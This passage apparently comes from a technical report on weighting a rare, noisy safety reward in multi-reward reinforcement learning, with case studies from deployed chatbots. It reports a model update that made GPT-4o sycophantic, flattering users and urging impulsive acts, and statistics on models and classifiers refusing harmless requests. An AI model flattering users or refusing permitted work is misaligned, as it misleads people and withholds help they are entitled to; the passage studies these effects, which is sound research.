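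Zheng and colleagues describe two more methods. SAW weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, and SA-MRPO weights each reward by how far its average is from the maximum. Suppose the safety reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one. The table gives the safety reward's weight relative to the success reward's, after normalization, at a violation rate of 1%. The last column uses the detector from the running example.

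| Method | Weight with correct labels | Weight with the noisy detector |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum first | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| DVAO | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| SAW | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| SA-MRPO | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DARA, symmetric | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The figures for GRPO and DVAO use the spread across all responses. In groups of eight responses, the weight is zero in most groups and larger in the rest. SA-MRPO's figure is for its simplest setting, where the weight is proportional to the remaining distance.

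When the labels are correct and the policy already follows a rule 99% of the time, the SA-MRPO and DARA weights differ by a factor of about 180. SA-MRPO gives the rule less weight because it treats the rule as nearly mastered, while DARA gives it more because it treats each remaining violation as especially valuable. For a serious harm, a developer would usually want DARA's weighting.

### What false alarms do to the weights

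False alarms raise the safety signal's weight in all four methods that depend on its spread or average. With the noisy detector, only about 8% of the variance in the flags reflects real differences in harm. The rest is error, but these methods don't separate it from the real differences.

DARA responds in the opposite way. False alarms raise the share of active groups from 7.7% to 37%, so the safety signal appears nearly five times as common as it is, and DARA's weight falls from 3.6 to 1.6. Because 88% of the flags are wrong, only 15% of the active groups contain a correct one, and the weight mostly amplifies errors. If the chatbot stopped causing harm altogether, false alarms would still make 34% of groups active, and the weight would be 1.7.

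The extra weight makes the updates noisier if the false alarms are random, and makes the policy avoid harmless features sooner if the false alarms are systematic. Limiting the amplification within groups doesn't separate true flags from false ones. For example, *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) sets a minimum for the number GRPO divides by, so that advantages don't become very large when a group's scores are nearly equal. A minimum high enough to affect a group of eight with one flag would reduce the effect of true and false flags equally.

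In the main experiments, Liu, Jiang, Girgis, Zheng and their colleagues used rewards that a program or simulator can check, such as correct answers, format, length and collisions, so they don't test any of this. Some other experiments use inexact signals. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO with scores from a vision-language model to improve prompts for image generation. Ichihara and colleagues trained a policy to choose among 50 actions using three rewards with random errors of very different sizes. When they summed the rewards before normalizing, the noisiest one dominated and the policy learned the other two slowly or not at all, but it learned all three when they normalized each reward first.

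Dividing by the spread helped in that test because the noisiest signal also had the largest spread. But noise can also dominate a signal with a small spread, and division then amplifies the noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that normalization is harmful when scores are noisy and close together. With a learned reward model, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses. A safety detector's flags on a mostly safe chatbot present a similar problem, since in most groups with a flag, the scores differ only because the detector made an error.

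### Larger groups and riskier prompts

Larger groups are more likely to contain a violation. At a violation rate of 1%, 27.5% of groups of 32 contain at least one, compared with 7.7% of groups of eight. Zheng and colleagues varied the group size from 4 to 32 while keeping 2,048 responses per step. With every method, models trained on larger groups learned the format sooner, and GDPO became reliable only with groups of 16 or more.

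For a rare violation, the gain would be smaller than these percentages suggest. A batch of 2,048 responses contains about 20 violations however the algorithm groups them. About 20 groups are active when each has eight responses, and about 18 when each has 32. Larger groups mainly raise the absolute value of a lone flag's advantage from 2.6 to 5.6, whether or not the flag is correct. With the noisy detector, 84% of groups of 32 would be active, but only 20% would contain a correct flag. The batch would also cover a quarter as many prompts with groups of 32 as with groups of eight.

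Violations also tend to cluster on certain prompts. Zheng and colleagues prove that using the average rate for every prompt overestimates the share of active groups. Suppose 2% of prompts lead to a violation half the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is still 1%, but only 2% of groups of eight are active. But nearly every group for a risky prompt is informative, so a developer who can identify those prompts could sample them more often.

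If risky prompts make up 20% of the batch instead of 2%, about 20% of groups contain both harmful and safe responses. The share of flags that are correct also rises from 12% to 61%, because the detector checks more harmful responses and fewer safe ones. Reweighting a signal or enlarging the groups cannot improve that share.

However, the batch no longer represents ordinary use. Its violation rate is 10%, although the chatbot still breaks the rule in only 1% of its ordinary responses. If the limit is 2%, an adaptive multiplier that uses the batch average will rise when it should fall, and the policy may become needlessly cautious. The developer can correct the average by weighting each response to a risky prompt by 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 and every other response by 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. These weights depend only on how common each kind of prompt is, so they remain valid as the violation rate falls.

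With correct labels, the weighted average matches the precision of an ordinary sample with about a twentieth as many responses. The noisy detector removes this advantage, because false alarms on ordinary prompts cause most of the uncertainty. The developer could instead set the multiplier from a separate sample of ordinary traffic and use the enriched batch only to train the policy. Without weights, that training would count risky prompts at ten times their share of traffic, for both the task reward and the cost.

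The developer also needs a way to find risky prompts. Choosing prompts on which the detector has often raised a flag would favor the harms it already catches. Prompts that lead to a kind of harm it always misses would become even rarer in the batch than in ordinary use.

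## What deployed systems have shown

OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models on several signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval among the factors in the company's rewards. It says that their relative weights shape the model's behavior but doesn't disclose them.

A company's account of a failure can establish what happened, in what order, and what the company believed at the time. Identifying which change caused the failure also requires training the same model without that change, and none of the accounts below includes such a comparison.

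### The sycophancy update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

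The tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because of positive signals from users. Two days after the rollout, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

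An added signal could have this effect even if neither signal contains random error. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. Training then favors flattery once the weight on the ratings exceeds 0.5.

The claim that a plentiful, clean signal overwhelmed a scarce, noisy safety signal is also an inference, because OpenAI didn't say how many ratings it used, how noisy either signal was, or whether the primary reward mainly measured safety. User ratings are cheap to collect, but OpenAI says they can favor agreeable answers, which is a systematic error in the reward. The case therefore looks more like a policy exploiting a flawed reward than like the effect of random noise in the safety signal.

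Other explanations are possible. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. It had first said that it focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. Retraining the model with every change except the ratings would help to separate these causes.

The decision to launch is stronger evidence that a well-measured signal can outweigh a poorly measured one, because OpenAI stated its reason. It chose to follow test results and user preferences over a few testers' impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

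User preferences can also be insensitive to safety. OpenAI later tested safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that the feature didn't make ordinary responses worse, but it also means that a preference test on such chats would measure almost none of the benefit of a safeguard for rare emergencies.

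### Finding 100 sensitive cases

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The last column of the table gives the number of randomly chosen messages that would contain 100 cases on average.

| Sign | Users in a week | Messages | Messages for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
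| heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 333,000 |

For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs.

OpenAI gave no rate per conversation, but its per-message figures allow a rough estimate. Assuming ten messages per conversation, if each affected conversation contains one message with signs of psychosis or mania, 0.1% of conversations are affected, and 100,000 random conversations would yield 100 cases. If all ten messages show such signs, finding 100 cases would take a million conversations. For suicidal thoughts or intent, it would take 20,000 to 200,000 conversations under the same assumptions.

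These are situations in which ChatGPT could respond badly, and actual bad responses are even rarer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used an automated grader to label about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. Per 100,000 responses, the grader flagged 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm, 5.2 for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 for encouraging unhealthy dependence. At those rates, collecting 100 flagged responses of each kind would require about 2.7 million, 1.9 million and 310,000 responses, respectively.

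False alarms alone could account for such figures, since a grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in 20,000 would produce 5 flags per 100,000 from a model that never reinforced a delusion. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and give no error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

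The measured level also varies between reports. Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, whereas the GPT-5.6 card forecasts 8.6. The mental health rate was higher for GPT-5.6, at about 20 compared with 5.2 for GPT-5.4. Some of these differences may reflect real differences between the models, but OpenAI had changed its simulation method and warned that the new rates could not be compared with its previous forecasts. The card instead compares two models simulated in the same way, which can show which model is safer but not whether either is below a fixed limit.

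### Disputed labels and difficult tests

The clinicians who agreed on 71–77% of ratings were judging responses to serious mental health situations. If every response had one correct rating and all clinicians were equally error-prone, this agreement would imply an error rate of 13% to 18%. Agreement beyond chance depends on the share of responses they called undesirable, which OpenAI did not report. Cohen's kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if that share was half, and 0.09 to 0.28 if it was a fifth.

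The safety signal here is therefore rare and disputed. But the report has no matching figure for how often clinicians agree on helpfulness, so it doesn't show that safety is more disputed.

Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses on one such test, about delusions, psychosis and mania, rose from 27.3% to 92.6% after an update. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly, which can exaggerate an improvement. For example, two equally safe models might each fail on 10% of prompts, with unrelated failures. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 90%.

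OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses to difficult mental health conversations fell by 65% in real traffic, less than the roughly 90% drop on the test. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their figure is not directly comparable.

Difficult tests can even mispredict whether a harm became more or less common. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases where the measured rate of a type of harm changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. OpenAI's difficult tests predicted the direction of change in seven. Three of the six failures were ties, in which neither model gave an unsafe answer on the test. In another, assistance with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in real use, while unsafe answers on the test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

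Using the new model to regenerate responses in a random sample of past conversations predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases. A developer who chooses between models using only difficult prompts may therefore be selecting on a noisy safety signal, even with thousands of prompts. Random conversations are more representative, but they rarely contain the worst harms. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a failure must occur in at least about 0.003% of conversations for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of containing it.

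### Do released models refuse too much?

In theory, frequent false alarms in training should push a policy toward refusing safe requests, because they can keep the measured cost above its limit, which keeps the multiplier rising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 allows a rough check. It reports how five models responded to harmful requests and to harmless ones on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives results first for the bare model and then for the claude.ai website, where the model also receives a *system prompt*, standing instructions that include safety rules.

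| Model | Harmful responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% → 1.49% | 0.01% → 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% (not on claude.ai) | 0.03% (not on claude.ai) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% → 1.21% | 0.35% → 0.55% |

The bare models refused fewer than 0.6% of harmless requests, and the safer ones didn't consistently refuse more of them. Sonnet 5, for instance, refused harmless requests most often but gave more harmful responses than three of the other models.

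This is weak evidence against the prediction. Anthropic tests for over-refusal before release, so it can correct or discard a model that refuses too much. The prediction is also about training with an adaptive multiplier and a detector that raises many false alarms, and the system card doesn't establish that Anthropic used either.

On claude.ai, all four available models gave fewer harmful responses and refused more harmless requests than the bare models did. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of 10,000 sensitive requests were harmful, Opus 5's results would mean about two fewer harmful responses and 38 more needless refusals. The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because Opus 5 always reasons before answering on claude.ai, while the bare model's results combine tests with and without reasoning. A system prompt also changes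 behavior without further training, so this comparison provides no evidence about errors in training labels.

Anthropic measured refusals much more precisely than behavior in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The margin of error for Opus 5's refusal rate was 0.02 percentage points. In the long conversations, the bare model responded appropriately 69% of the time, with a margin of 9 points. The other four models scored between 54% and 63%, with margins of 10 to 14 points, so the test can't reliably rank them. A developer choosing among these models could detect a very small increase in needless refusals but miss a substantial decline in how they handle a user at risk.

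In Anthropic's tests of its programming tool, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary caveats. A stricter refusal threshold would produce the Sonnet result, while the Astra result suggests that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Neither company attributes its result to the error rate of a training signal.

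The prediction is hard to test further because these reports do not give the missed-harm and false-alarm rates of the graders used in training. Anthropic charts the share of harmful cybersecurity requests that its deployed classifiers catch, which is 1 − m on its test examples, but those classifiers monitor the finished model. A direct test would need the false-alarm rate of the training grader. Ideally, a developer would train the same model with two graders that differ only in that rate and compare how often the resulting policies refuse harmless requests.

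### False alarms accepted on purpose

The clearest public evidence of frequent false alarms comes from classifiers that monitor a model in use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because it considered the possible harm catastrophic and could not yet reliably separate dangerous requests from innocent ones. When the classifier flagged a request, a less capable model answered instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of all Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, so most users would not have noticed.

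For people with biology questions, the effect was much larger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new version still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at most about 15% of the original fallbacks were for requests it wants to block. That limit is close to the running example, in which 12% of flags are correct, although the announcement doesn't include how many harmful requests the new classifier misses.

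OpenAI made a similar choice for cybersecurity. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

A false alarm from a deployed safety classifier affects one request, and the company can fix the problem by replacing the classifier. But a policy trained on the output of Fable 5's original biology classifier could have learned to avoid biology, and retraining the classifier afterwards would not have undone that.
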